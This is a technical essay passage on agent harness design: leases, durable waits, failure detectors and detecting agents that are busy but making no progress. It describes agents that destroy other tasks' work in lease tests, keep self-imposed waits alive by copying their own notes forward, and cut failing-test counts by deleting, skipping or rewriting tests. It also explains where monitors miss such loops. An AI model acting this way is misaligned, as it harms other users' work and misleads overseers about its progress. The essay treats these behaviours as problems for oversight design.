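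The model can instead renew the lease by calling a tool. But it can't do this in the middle of a long answer. In the timing tests, one agent reasoned for ten minutes before checking a clock, and it would have lost any lease shorter than that. A model may also fail to renew the lease once the instructions for doing so are far back in the conversation. When it does renew, this shows only that it judged it should continue, and a looping agent may well make the same judgment.

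A missed renewal can cause a healthy holder to lose its work. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested leases on the files, network ports, locks and computing capacity that agents share, using 60 scenarios in which a new task could succeed by wrecking one already running. Models prompted to preserve existing work still wrecked the running task in 73.3% of cases. When a program checked each action against a register of leases, the models wrecked no running tasks, and the share of cases in which the new task succeeded and the old one survived rose from 21.7% to 91.7%. A lock that admitted one action at a time but didn't record who owned the resource gave no protection.

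These results come from two small models and invented cases, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for its success rate in practice. In one clear failure, a healthy task missed its renewal, and the program let another task destroy it because the lease had expired. Zhu and colleagues conclude that expiry alone doesn't establish that the holder has stopped. They suggest more reliable renewal, a health check before takeover, or a supervisor that confirms the holder is still running.

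A health check would not remove a looping agent either, because its process is healthy. For that, renewal has to depend on progress. A harness could apply these rules:

1. During a single model or tool call, renew automatically until the call reaches its own timeout.
2. Between steps, renew only if the progress measure has improved since the last renewal.
3. If it hasn't improved, allow one more term and alert the overseer.
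4. After a fixed number of renewals, stop renewing until the overseer agrees.

The first rule keeps an agent from losing its lease during a slow call, and the second stops an agent from holding a task merely by being busy. The third allows work that shows no measurable result for a while, such as reading unfamiliar code.

If the progress measure could only fall and had to stop at zero, renewals would eventually end without the cap, but they could go on for far too long. If the measure were the number of failing tests, and an agent fixed one of 800 during each ten-minute lease, it could keep renewing for more than five days. Most measures can also get worse again, so an agent might repair a test, break it and repair it again, showing an improvement every other time. With a cap of 12 renewals, the overseer would have to look at the task after a little over two hours.

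An agent waiting for an approval makes no progress, so these rules would take its task away. The agent should give up the lease when the wait begins and leave the wait record in its place, so other agents can see why the task is idle. When the approval arrives, the agent that resumes the task takes a new lease with a higher token.

Zhu and colleagues tested health checks rather than progress checks, so their results don't show how often these rules would interrupt an agent doing useful but slow work. Operators could measure this by running the rules with alerts only for a few weeks before the harness starts taking tasks away from agents whose leases expire.

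### Expiry dates for an agent's own notes

An agent's note such as "do not proceed until the documentation is signed off" works like a permanent lock because it blocks the agent's work and nobody is responsible for removing it. Giving the note an expiry date makes it more like a lease.

Gray and Cheriton explain that in the internet's system for looking up addresses, a server attaches a time-to-live to each answer, and other computers may keep a copy for that long. The copy is only a hint because the address may change in the meantime, so anyone relying on it needs another way to notice the change. An agent should treat its own notes the same way, because the reason for a note may have disappeared since the agent wrote it.

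When a note expires, the harness should search again for the reason behind it, using the same checks that distinguish a real dependency from a self-imposed wait. If the reason still holds, the harness renews the note. If a complete search finds no reason outside the agent's own text, the harness lets the note lapse.

The agent's own text must never count as a reason to renew. Otherwise, the release agent could keep renewing "documentation sign-off: pending" by copying it into each new status summary. Gray and Cheriton describe a similar problem, in which an idle workstation that renews automatically keeps holding files that nobody there is using. For the same reason, the expiry date should be counted from the note's first appearance in the original log, because counting from the latest copy would let every summary reset it.

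Searching again takes little effort, so the lease term can be short. A day might suit most notes, though a note about a server restart could expire within the hour. The term matters more when the search needs a person's help, because an agent that asks the manager every morning to reconfirm five old notes would soon be a nuisance.

A lapsed note removes one reason for waiting, but the agent still needs any approval that the policy requires. The overseer should hear about the lapse, as with the sign-off that the release agent closed. Suppose the agent wrote "do not upload before Thursday" after a phone call in which an engineer mentioned repairs. If nobody recorded the call, the search would find no source for the note, and only a report that it had lapsed would give the engineer a chance to object.

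### Waits that outlast a process

Some waits last longer than any single run of the agent's software. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. In that time, the computer may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all.

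Durable execution is a way of writing programs that can survive such failures. The system records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning but skips the recorded steps and uses their stored results. The stock agent would therefore not need to collect its quotes again after a restart.

If the computer crashes after placing an order but before recording that it did so, the system still can't tell whether the order went through, and repeating the step may buy the parts twice. Crewroom records an action before starting it, so after a crash it can at least warn the model that the action's outcome is unknown. Repeating the order would be harmless if both attempts used the same order number and the supplier recognised the second as a duplicate.

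The timer has to survive the restart too. Restate, which sells durable execution software, points out that an ordinary sleep command is lost when its process ends. Its requirements for a durable wait include a stored wakeup and a timer that keeps the remaining time. A 48-hour timer that started over after each restart would never expire on a computer that restarted every night. The process should also use no resources while it waits, since an approval may take a month. *L3M* (2026), a system from Amazon, handles this with a background program on each computer that wakes an agent when a message arrives or a timer is due.

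A stored deadline needs to be a calendar time, such as Wednesday at noon, because a count of seconds since the computer started means nothing after a restart. Kleppmann notes, however, that calendar clocks can jump when somebody sets them or a time server corrects them. A one-minute error is harmless in a two-day wait but could ruin a two-minute lease. Joshi adds that a time limit can run out while a computer sleeps. If a laptop sleeps for an hour during a ten-minute wait, the limit will have passed when it wakes, although the other side had almost no chance to answer. The harness should then check once more before reporting a failure.

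Durable execution restores the information the agent had when it went to sleep, some of which may now be false. For example, when Prakash's stock agent wakes, the supplier may have raised its price since the manager approved the purchase. The record would correctly show an approval, but for the old price. To catch this, the agent should store the facts its next action relies on with the wait record, and the harness should compare them with the current facts when it wakes the agent.

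Suppose the release manager is ill and approves the new version on Monday instead of Friday. The harness wakes the release agent, which has a passed test run, an approval and a stored publish command. Before publishing, the harness checks that the approval and the test result both refer to the version it is about to publish, that the release policy is unchanged, that the publishing password still works and that no other agent has taken the task with a higher token. It finds that a developer added a fix on Saturday. Friday's test result and Monday's approval don't cover that fix, so the agent can either publish Friday's version without it or run new tests and request approval for the version that includes it.

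## Judging whether the awaited party is dead, slow or working

Suppose the release agent's test server stops responding at 10:35 and a timeout expires at 10:45. The server may have crashed, it may be busy with one slow test, or the network may be losing its replies. Restarting the tests makes sense only if the server has crashed, but the agent has the same evidence in all three cases.

Waiting longer can show that a server has crashed only if there is a limit on how slow a healthy server can be. Suppose the server either crashes at 10:35 or slows down and replies at 10:50. At 10:45 the agent has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule that relies on those messages gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one. The agent could wait until 11:00, but a slow server might reply at 11:05. If a healthy server always replied within ten minutes and the network lost nothing, ten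 minutes of silence would prove a crash.

Evidence from a source other than the awaited party can help. For example, the server's operating system can report that the test program has exited. In *HearthNet* (2026), a team of agents that runs a smart home uses a message service that announces unexpected disconnections. A disconnection is weaker evidence than an exit, because the agent may still be working after losing its connection.

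### What the impossibility theorem proves

Researchers link this ambiguity to a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. The theorem concerns consensus, in which a group of processes (running programs) must agree on a value, 0 or 1. Each process starts with a value of its own and can't change its decision once it has made one. The model makes these assumptions:

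- The processes are deterministic.
- Every message to a working process arrives exactly once, but it may take any length of time.
- A process may run at any speed, and the processes have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts.
- No process can detect that another has died.

A protocol is partially correct if its processes never decide on different values and both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes. The theorem is that every partially correct protocol has at least one run in which no process ever decides, even though at most one process stops and every message to the others arrives.

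The proof by Fischer and colleagues follows undecided states of the group, meaning states from which both outcomes are still possible. It first shows that every such protocol has an undecided starting state, and then that from any undecided state, the network can deliver any waiting message at a moment that leaves the group undecided. An unlucky schedule that does this for each process in turn postpones the decision forever. No process stops in that run, but the problem arises because one might, so the others can't safely wait for a process that may be dead.

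The theorem needs only one endless run per protocol, so it doesn't imply that agreement usually fails. Fischer and colleagues write that their result doesn't rule out practical solutions, and they suggest weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also give a protocol that always works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies later, even though no process knows at first which ones are dead.

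The theorem's model assumes that a dead process looks like a slow one; the theorem doesn't prove it. The release agent has a clock and doesn't have to agree on anything with its test server, so the theorem doesn't show that its timeouts are futile. The theorem is more relevant to a team of agents that must agree on which of them will publish the release, if there is no known limit on how long any of them might take to answer.

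### Failure detectors that can make mistakes

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, got around the theorem by adding a failure detector to the model. Each process has a detector that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The detector may list a healthy process and later remove it.

Completeness requires a detector to catch crashes, and accuracy limits its false suspicions. Neither is useful alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process and accurate by suspecting none. Chandra and Toueg define two forms of completeness and four of accuracy. In the following table, a "correct" process is one that never crashes.

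| Property | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Every correct process eventually suspects every crashed process permanently |
| Weak completeness | For each crashed process, at least one correct process eventually suspects it permanently |
| Strong accuracy | Nobody suspects a process before it crashes |
| Weak accuracy | There is at least one correct process that nobody ever suspects |
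| Eventual strong accuracy | After some time, no correct process suspects another correct process |
| Eventual weak accuracy | After some time, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects |

The pairs make eight classes of detector, but the difference between strong and weak completeness matters little because processes can turn the weak form into the strong one by sending their lists to one another. Each process adds the names it receives to its own list and removes the sender, since the sender was evidently alive when it sent the message.

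The weakest pair, weak completeness with eventual weak accuracy, is enough to solve consensus if a majority of processes are correct. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no algorithm can implement such a detector under the theorem's assumptions. Implementing one in a real system requires some regularity in the system's timing.

A guarantee of eventual good behaviour has no deadline, so no log can refute it, as with any liveness property. Chandra and Toueg explain that, in practice, the good behaviour only has to last long enough for the processes to finish their work.

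They also describe how timeouts can provide it. Every process regularly announces that it is alive. If an announcement is late, the others suspect that the sender has crashed. If it then arrives, they drop the suspicion and lengthen their timeout for that sender. Suppose a healthy server is never silent for more than 12 minutes, but nobody knows this. A harness that starts with a one-minute timeout and adds a minute after each mistake will wrongly suspect the server at most 11 times. The method works less well if silences have no maximum length, as with a manager who might be away for a day or a month. Lengthening the timeout then makes mistakes rarer but also delays the discovery of every later crash.

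This theory is perhaps most useful for agents in its treatment of errors. If a detector keeps making errors, Chandra and Toueg's algorithms may never reach a decision (a loss of liveness), but they never reach conflicting ones (which would violate safety). *HearthNet* has a similar design. Its root agent marks another agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeat intervals (60 seconds by default), then checks a log to see which of that agent's subtasks are finished. It reissues an unfinished subtask only if another live agent can do it and can get a new lease. If the suspected agent comes back and tries to use its old lease, the root agent refuses the command.

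According to Chandra and Toueg, an older system called Isis forced a wrongly suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. A harness that kills every silent agent does the same thing, and any work the agent had not saved is lost.

### Measuring speed and accuracy

A detector can satisfy these definitions and still be too slow. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, give the example of a detector that notices a crash after an hour, which is useless to an application that must reach many decisions a minute. They propose three main measures:

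- **Detection time** runs from the crash until the detector starts to suspect the process permanently.
- **Mistake recurrence time** runs from one false suspicion to the next. The mistake rate is 1 divided by its average.
- **Mistake duration** is how long the detector takes to withdraw a false suspicion.

Describing a detector's accuracy takes at least two numbers, how often it makes mistakes and what fraction of the time it is right. Suppose three detectors are watching a healthy agent. Detector A alternates between trusting it for 12 minutes and suspecting it for four. Detector B trusts it for three minutes and suspects it for one. Both are right 75% of the time, but B makes four times as many mistakes. Detector C alternates between eight minutes of trust and eight of suspicion, so it makes mistakes as often as A but is right only half the time. If every alarm interrupts the overseer,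 B is the worst. If a harness consults the detector only when it has a task to hand out, A and B are equally good and C is the worst.

Chen and colleagues also found a fault in the usual heartbeat timer, which restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. The longer the last heartbeat before a crash takes to arrive, the later the overseer learns of the crash. Suppose an agent's harness sends a heartbeat every minute, the overseer's timer is set to 90 seconds, and the agent's machine crashes just after sending the 10:00 heartbeat. If that heartbeat takes 40 seconds to arrive, the timer expires at 10:02:10 instead of 10:01:30.

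Their remedy is to give each heartbeat a fixed due time, counted from when the harness should have sent it. If the limit is 30 seconds, the overseer suspects a crash when the 10:01 heartbeat hasn't arrived by 10:01:30, however slow the previous one was. Among detectors with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time, this one is most likely to judge a healthy process correctly at a random moment. But it needs signals sent on a schedule, which ordinary code in the harness can provide and a model can't, because a model doesn't finish its steps at fixed times.

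### The phi accrual detector

A harness can react mildly to a slight suspicion and firmly to a strong one if its failure detector reports a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004) designed such a detector in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* and called the level φ (phi). In their example, a master program hands out jobs to workers. When φ for a silent worker reaches a low threshold, the master stops sending it new jobs. At a moderate threshold, the master gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high one it removes the worker from its list.

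The definition is

φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and P(t) is the chance that a gap between heartbeats lasts longer than t. If one gap in ten lasts that long, φ is 1. If one in a thousand does, φ is 3. The detector calculates φ as follows:

1. It records when each heartbeat arrives and keeps a fixed number of recent gaps, 1,000 in most of the experiments.
2. It works out the mean and standard deviation of these gaps.
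3. It assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and finds the chance of a gap longer than the present silence.
4. It takes the logarithm of that chance and changes the sign.

Suppose heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A silence of 16 seconds is three standard deviations above the mean. If the gaps are normally distributed, the chance of a longer one is 0.00135, so φ is about 2.9. After 20 seconds, φ is about 6.5.

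A φ of 2.9 means that few healthy gaps last this long, not that the process is almost certainly dead. The chance that it is dead also depends on how common crashes are. If a process crashes once in every 1,000 gaps, then 1,000 gaps will contain about one crash and 1.35 healthy silences of more than 16 seconds, so only about 43% of suspicions at this threshold would be correct. If it crashes once in every 10,000 gaps, about 7% would be correct.

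The normal distribution is also a doubtful assumption, even for the network that Hayashibara and colleagues tested. They sent almost six million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over a week in April 2004. The computer sent them at very regular intervals, but the gaps between arrivals had a mean of 103.9 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 104.1. In a normal distribution with those figures, about one gap in six would be negative, which is impossible. Most of the real gaps were near 100 milliseconds, and a few were very long because the network had lost messages. The longest run of losses lasted about two minutes.

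These losses show how far φ can be from a true probability. In theory, only one gap in 100 million should reach a φ of 8, yet the network lost about one heartbeat in 250. The detector's mistake rate fell markedly as the threshold rose from 8 to 12, because the detector began to tolerate the loss of a single heartbeat only in that range. It is safer to treat φ as a score and to choose the threshold by counting false alarms. Used that way, the detector did about as well as the one by Chen and colleagues, slightly better when both had to react fast and slightly worse when both were cautious. Software still uses the method with its original assumption, for example *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* in Apache Pekko, a toolkit for programs that run on many machines.

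### Step times of real agents

A harness could treat each new step as a heartbeat from the agent, but steps arrive much less regularly than heartbeats. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests from two weeks on a large commercial agent platform. While an agent was working by itself with tools, the median time between the starts of consecutive requests was 8.29 seconds, but a tenth of these intervals exceeded 51.45 seconds.

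A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the bell curve, allows for such a long tail. The one that fits both figures has a standard deviation of ln(51.45/8.29)/1.28, or about 1.42, on the logarithmic scale. Under this distribution, the same level of suspicion requires a much longer silence:

| φ | Heartbeats with mean 10 s, deviation 2 s | Agent steps, log-normal fit |
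|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 1.6 | 14 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 2.9 | 16 seconds | 9.9 minutes |

The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation, since the fit uses only two points and the second is the 90th percentile. The curve places the slowest 1% of steps above 3.8 minutes, and a different dataset suggests that it is realistic at least that far. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 357,000 steps from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, and in 1% of those steps the tools alone took more than 3.2 minutes.

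A standard φ detector would raise too many false alarms on these steps. The fitted log-normal distribution has a mean of 23 seconds and a standard deviation of 59. For a detector that used a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, φ would reach 2.9 after 199 seconds, which means that one healthy step in 740 should last that long. Under the log-normal distribution, about one in 78 does. With an alarm at that level, an agent that took a few hundred steps in a day would trigger several false alarms.

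The harness can judge silence more accurately if it accounts for what the agent is doing. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, the gap between two requests exceeded five minutes 0.7% of the time after the agent ran a command, but about 7% of the time after it called a sub-agent or asked the user a question. Five minutes of silence therefore gives a φ of about 2.2 after a command and 1.2 after a sub-agent call or a question. Averages would not show this difference. The median gap for a sub-agent was only 1.4 seconds, yet 1% of those gaps lasted more than 14 minutes.

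To estimate φ for each tool, the harness needs records from many runs. Hayashibara and colleagues found that their detector made fewer mistakes with more samples, up to the 10,000 they tried. Half of the sessions that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded had no more than 15 steps that followed a tool's result, and only about one in a hundred had more than 1,100, so a detector that learned from the current session alone would usually have too little data.

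Only 4% of the tool calls in *TraceLab* took more than a minute, but they made up 85% of the total time spent on tools. An overseer who checks on an agent by hand at a random moment during tool use will therefore usually find it silent in the middle of a long call, which is most likely healthy.

### When the monitor sees health and the user sees failure

All these detectors look for crashes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) credits Huang and others (2017) with identifying another kind of fault, gray failure, in which a component works badly for the people or programs that depend on it while its monitor reports that it is healthy. For example, a test server might answer every health check but never start a test.

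The monitor and the users observe different behaviour because they make different requests. Huang, Guo and colleagues argue in a follow-up, *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (2018), that detection should draw on what a component's requesters observe. In their tests, existing methods found only one of the failures in under five minutes. *Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* (2025) similarly criticises cloud monitoring that relies on a single kind of signal from each machine.

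*MeshHeal* (2026) applies the idea to networks of agents. It counts an agent as degraded when the agent still communicates and returns valid responses but has become worse at some tasks. Agents can recover between tasks, so a system that stops sending work to a degraded agent needs a way to detect the recovery.

Wu's study covers a personal assistant that Wu runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs, more than 4,000 automated tests and 827 further checks. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator showed no problem. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output discovered about 70% of them.

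In one incident, an error page ended up in a stored file that the assistant's model later read as news. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened (Hugging Face hosts AI models), and the assistant delivered it as usual. Reports kept arriving on time, so a monitor that checked only for new reports would have missed the fault. Wu chose only incidents that had escaped the automatic checks, all from one system, so the 70% doesn't describe agent failures in general. The study does show that many tests and health checks can all miss the same fault.

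Agents are especially prone to gray failure because the harness sends the heartbeat but the model chooses the actions. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that repeated tool failures can trap an agent in a recovery loop that uses up turns without meaningful progress. Retries most often involved the tools for running commands and for reading and editing files. Sub-agents could take up much of the time without being prone to failure, so a monitor that looked only for slow calls would watch the wrong tools.

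An overseer needs a progress signal as well as a heartbeat. How to construct one is a separate problem, but even a rough signal narrows the possibilities:

| | Progress | No progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Heartbeat** | The agent is working | A slow step, a genuine wait, a self-imposed wait or livelock |
| **No heartbeat** | The heartbeat or the network has failed, but the work continues | A crash, a lost connection or a sleeping computer |

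The φ detector helps with the bottom row. In the top right cell, it gives low suspicion for all four possibilities, which is correct as far as crashes are concerned. The wait record can then show whether the agent has an open wait and where the requirement came from.

The status protocol proposed by Gosmar and colleagues combines its progress counter with a heartbeat so that its server can distinguish a stalled agent from an unreachable one. The protocol also accepts reports from supervisors, guardrail programs and other agents, much like Huang and colleagues' proposal to ask the requesters. If three agents have questioned the release agent and received no useful answer, their reports are better evidence that something is wrong than the heartbeat is that the agent is healthy.

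The protocol also gives a missing heartbeat a definite meaning, because each agent declares how often it will send one and every server applies the same rules when one doesn't arrive. In ordinary monitoring, a missing record may mean that an agent has died, that it did nothing, or that the monitoring system dropped the record to save space.

### Which waits the theory covers

Failure detectors are useful when an agent is waiting for a sub-agent, tool or model provider that may have crashed. The harness can monitor each one with heartbeats, choose a threshold from past gaps between heartbeats, and judge the detector by its detection time and mistake rate. For a model provider, the harness may have to treat pieces of the reply as heartbeats, and the gaps between those pieces have a long tail.

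In Chandra and Toueg's model, a crashed process never comes back, and Chen and colleagues treat a process that recovers as a new one with a new identity. This assumption needs adjusting for agents, which often restart from saved state under their old names. The harness can distinguish a restarted agent from its earlier run by giving it a new lease with a higher fencing token.

The theory doesn't cover a live agent that has chosen to wait. Fischer and colleagues call a process faulty only if it eventually stops taking steps. An agent that reformats the same documentation forever never stops taking steps, so it isn't faulty. An agent that sleeps until a message arrives isn't faulty either, provided that its harness keeps checking for messages. Under strong accuracy, a detector must not suspect such agents, so a perfect failure detector would never raise an alarm about the release agent's wait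 for a documentation sign-off.

The same gap can mislead whoever is waiting for the agent. Suppose a second agent is waiting for the release agent to publish so it can announce the release. Its failure detector correctly reports that the release agent is alive, so the second agent keeps waiting. It would have to read the release agent's wait record, or notice that the work has stopped advancing, to find out that the release won't be published.

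## Detecting activity without progress

A failure detector can't detect that a live agent has stopped making progress, so the overseer needs another method. Software engineers have a well-developed one for ordinary programs, but only part of it works for agents.

### Searching for cycles without progress

SPIN is a model checker, a program that explores the states a simplified model of a system can reach. Holzmann (1997) reports in *The Model Checker SPIN* that SPIN had found design errors in systems ranging from distributed algorithms to the code that controls telephone exchanges.

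SPIN can't determine what a system is for, so the designer labels the states that count as progress. According to *progress*, a manual page for SPIN's modelling language Promela, designers typically label points where, for example, a sequence number increases or a receiver accepts valid data. SPIN can then check whether every infinite execution keeps passing through labelled states.

SPIN checks this by searching for a non-progress cycle, a loop of reachable states that contains no labelled state. Searching for cycles is enough because the model has a finite number of states, so an execution that never ends must keep revisiting some of them. If it has stopped passing through labelled states, the stretch between two visits to the same state is a non-progress cycle. Conversely, a system that can complete such a cycle once can repeat it forever. *Improving Non-Progress Cycle Checks* (2009) notes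 that engineers use this search mainly to find livelocks.

For the two people who keep stepping aside in a corridor, the designer would label the state in which they have passed each other as progress. SPIN would then find the cycle from "both on the left" to "both on the right" and back, because it analyzes the rules they follow instead of a log of their movements.

This search is much less useful for an agent. SPIN reports what a system could do, and a language model could always read the same file once more. A faithful SPIN model of almost any agent would therefore contain a non-progress cycle unless the harness limited the number of steps. The overseer wants to know whether the agent is in such a cycle now, which requires watching it run. Labelling progress in advance still helps, because somebody also has to decide what a monitor should count as progress.

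### Receive livelock

A machine can also be fully occupied with necessary work that never produces a result. *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1997) describes this fault in computers that forward network traffic. Each arriving packet of data interrupts the processor, and handling the interrupt takes priority over other work. If packets arrive fast enough, the processor spends all its time receiving them and forwards none. The queue of received packets fills up, and the machine then discards packets it has already partly processed. Under heavy load, the paper's redesigned system stops taking interrupts and collects packets in limited batches, which leaves time for forwarding.

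An agent can get into the same position if its harness wakes it for every notice. Suppose the release agent takes 20 seconds to read a notice and decide it requires no action. At two notices a minute, it has a third of its time left for the release, and at three it has none, although its log shows it handling every notice promptly. The harness can prevent this by combining notices, by delivering only those that match an open wait record, or by reserving some steps for the task itself.

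An agent can also cause the problem by checking too much. While the tests run, the release agent might check the test server, then the approval form, then the team's chat, and then start again, without ever writing the announcement. Each check is legitimate polling, so the overseer has to look at the work left undone to notice the problem.

### Summarising the state of the work

The simplest run-time version of SPIN's method would compare each state with earlier ones and raise an alarm when one recurs. This fails for agents because the model's next action depends on the whole transcript, which makes the transcript part of the state. The transcript grows at every step, so the state never recurs, even if the agent keeps running the same command.

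The harness can instead compare summaries of the work over time. For a coding agent, a summary might contain a hash of each source file (a short code that changes when the file's contents change), the names of the failing tests and the list of open tickets. It should leave out log files and timestamps, which change even when nothing useful happens. If the agent adds a line and then removes it, the hashes return to their earlier values, even if the agent has written a lot in between.

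A recurring summary is weaker evidence than a recurring state in SPIN. The agent may have learned something from the attempt it just undid, and undoing a failed repair before trying another is good practice. It is more suspicious when the agent returns to the same files a third time by making the same two edits. The summary may also omit something that matters. If the agent is repairing records in a remote database, hashes of its local files will not change even when the work is going well.

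Some existing tools monitor the state of the work. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)*, written for agents that operate a computer through its screen, flags a run when a digest of the screenshot or state never changes. Other tools monitor the agent's activity instead. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch* treats growth of the session log as the sign that an agent is alive, so, like the progress counter proposed by Gosmar and colleagues, it can miss an agent that is active but making no progress.

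### A stall rule for a coding agent

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails 12 of its tests. The harness runs the tests after every step, and the number of failures goes 12, 9, 10, 9, 10, 9. A rule that compared each count with the previous one would see progress at every drop from 10 to 9, although the agent may be breaking and repairing the same test. Comparing each count with the lowest so far avoids this:

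| Step | Failing tests | Lowest so far | Steps since a new best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The stall rule raises an alarm when k steps in a row bring no new lowest failure count. The lowest count so far never rises or goes below zero, so it is the kind of falling quantity that Alpern and Schneider describe in proofs of liveness. An agent that starts with 12 failures can reach a new low at most 12 times. If k is 30, it will either get every test to pass or trigger an alarm within 12 × 30 = 360 steps. A fixed limit of 360 steps would also end the run by then, but the stall rule would flag this agent at step 31.

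The choice of k depends on how often a healthy agent makes progress. Suppose it has a 0.1 chance of reaching a new best at each step, regardless of what happened before. The chance of no new best in k steps is then 0.9ᵏ, which is about 4% for k = 30 and 1% for k = 44.

Those percentages apply to one stretch of work, from one new best to the next. An agent that repairs its last nine tests one at a time goes through nine such stretches, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32% with k = 30 and 8% with k = 44. To keep that chance to 1% for the whole repair, k has to be about 65.

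A longer limit delays detection. The curve fitted to step times from Zheng and colleagues has a mean of 23 seconds, so 30 steps would take about 12 minutes and 65 steps about 25. The better limit depends on how serious a false alarm would be.

Assuming a constant chance of progress is also too optimistic, since agents often repair the easy tests first. If the chance falls to 0.05 towards the end, a limit of 44 steps will produce a false alarm in about 10% of stretches. To avoid this assumption, the harness can count the steps between new bests in past successful runs and set k at a high percentile of those counts, much as engineers set timeouts.

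The limit should also be longer when the harness runs the tests less often. If it runs them every ten steps, a limit of 30 steps gives the agent only three chances to show an improvement. The harness should stop counting steps while the agent can do nothing but wait for a dependency that the harness has verified, so that necessary waiting doesn't count as a stall.

### How a progress measure can mislead

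An agent can reduce the number of failing tests without repairing the program by deleting a test, marking it to be skipped or rewriting it to accept the wrong answer. It might do this in good faith, because it believes the test is out of date. To stop such edits from affecting the count, the harness can store the original tests where the agent can't edit them, run those, and treat a missing test as a failure. If a test really is out of date, the overseer can approve a new version and restart the count.

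The number of failing tests can also fall by accident. An error that prevents the program from starting may stop the test run before any test has failed, and a harness that counts only failures would record zero. Counting the named tests that pass prevents this mistake. If some tests fail at random, a lucky run might record eight failures when nine tests are still broken, and the agent would then have to get down to seven to show any progress. The harness should repeat the tests before it accepts a new best.

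Other measures are easier to manipulate. An agent whose progress is measured by the number of tickets it closes could close them as "won't fix", or split one ticket into ten small ones and close those. In general, the more easily an agent can change a number without doing the task, the less useful that number is as a measure of progress.

Long investigations cause the opposite error, a false alarm. An agent might read code for 60 steps, then fix all nine remaining test failures by editing one faulty line. With k = 44, the stall rule would raise an alarm 16 steps before that edit. Reorganising a large program can look even worse, because the number of failures may rise from 9 to 40 before it falls to zero.

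One remedy is to accept other signs of progress, such as reading a file for the first time or ruling out a possible cause with a test. Similarly, the Promela manual suggests labelling message loss as "pseudo" progress when endless losses are of secondary interest, so that SPIN doesn't report executions in which the network loses messages forever.

Each extra label can also hide a real livelock. If reading any file counts as progress, an agent can reread one file forever without triggering an alarm. If only files it hasn't read count, it will eventually run out of them, but in a large project that could take thousands of steps. A harness could therefore let signs of investigation postpone an alarm once or twice, and after that require a better test result or the overseer's consent.

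### Rules that look for repeated actions

Many harnesses monitor the agent's actions because that works for any task and doesn't require anyone to define progress. The stuck detector in OpenHands, which is on by default, looks for five patterns in the history since the user's last message:

| Pattern | Threshold | A loop it should catch | A similar loop it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times | Reading an unchanged file | Rerunning tests whose output includes the time taken |
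| The same action gives an error | 3 times | Uploading with an expired password | Trying a slightly different upload command each time |
| The agent sends messages without user input or meaningful progress | 3 messages in a row | "Ready to publish", three times | The same messages with a needless file check between them |
| Two actions alternate, each with its own result | 6 cycles | Adding and removing the same line | Rotating through three edits |
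| The conversation exceeds the length that the model can read | Repeated errors | Attempts to shorten the conversation that keep failing | Summaries that fit but keep losing the same fact |

The detector can stop the run when it finds one of these patterns. It compares the contents of events, except for their identifiers and timestamps. An action's contents include the tool, its input, and the "thought" that the model wrote alongside it. Running the same command four times would therefore not match the first pattern if the model explained it differently each time.

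The agent that alternates between nine and ten failing tests might also escape detection. If it makes exactly the same two edits with the same thoughts, the detector should catch it after six cycles. If each edit is a little different, none of the five patterns applies, but the stall rule would still catch it because that rule uses only the test results.

The detector can also miss loops when a model requests several actions in one call. CLFutureX, a contributor to OpenHands, pointed out in a proposed change that the existing checks assume one action per call. When a call contains several, the checks fail to pair each action with its result and miss loops made up of several actions. The proposed check groups events by model call before comparing them.

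Starting the detector from the user's last message makes sense when a person has given new instructions. But a harness may send an automatic "please continue" in the user's name whenever the agent stops. Each of these messages would reset the detector, so a loop with one in every round might never reach a threshold.

Exact matching can also raise false alarms because it reveals little about why an agent repeats an action. If the release agent checks its test server four times and gets "running" each time, the checks could match the pattern of same action and same result, even though the wait is genuine. In OpenHands' own demonstration, the user asks the agent to run the same command five times, and the detector reports that the agent is stuck while the agent is following the instruction.

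AG2, another agent framework, has a *LoopDetector* that warns after three identical tool calls in a row. It compares the tool's name and inputs but not the result, so it would warn about the release agent even if the server reported 200, 400 and then 600 finished tests. A warning does less damage than a forced stop, but an overseer who receives many such warnings will probably start ignoring them.

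### How often agents repeat themselves

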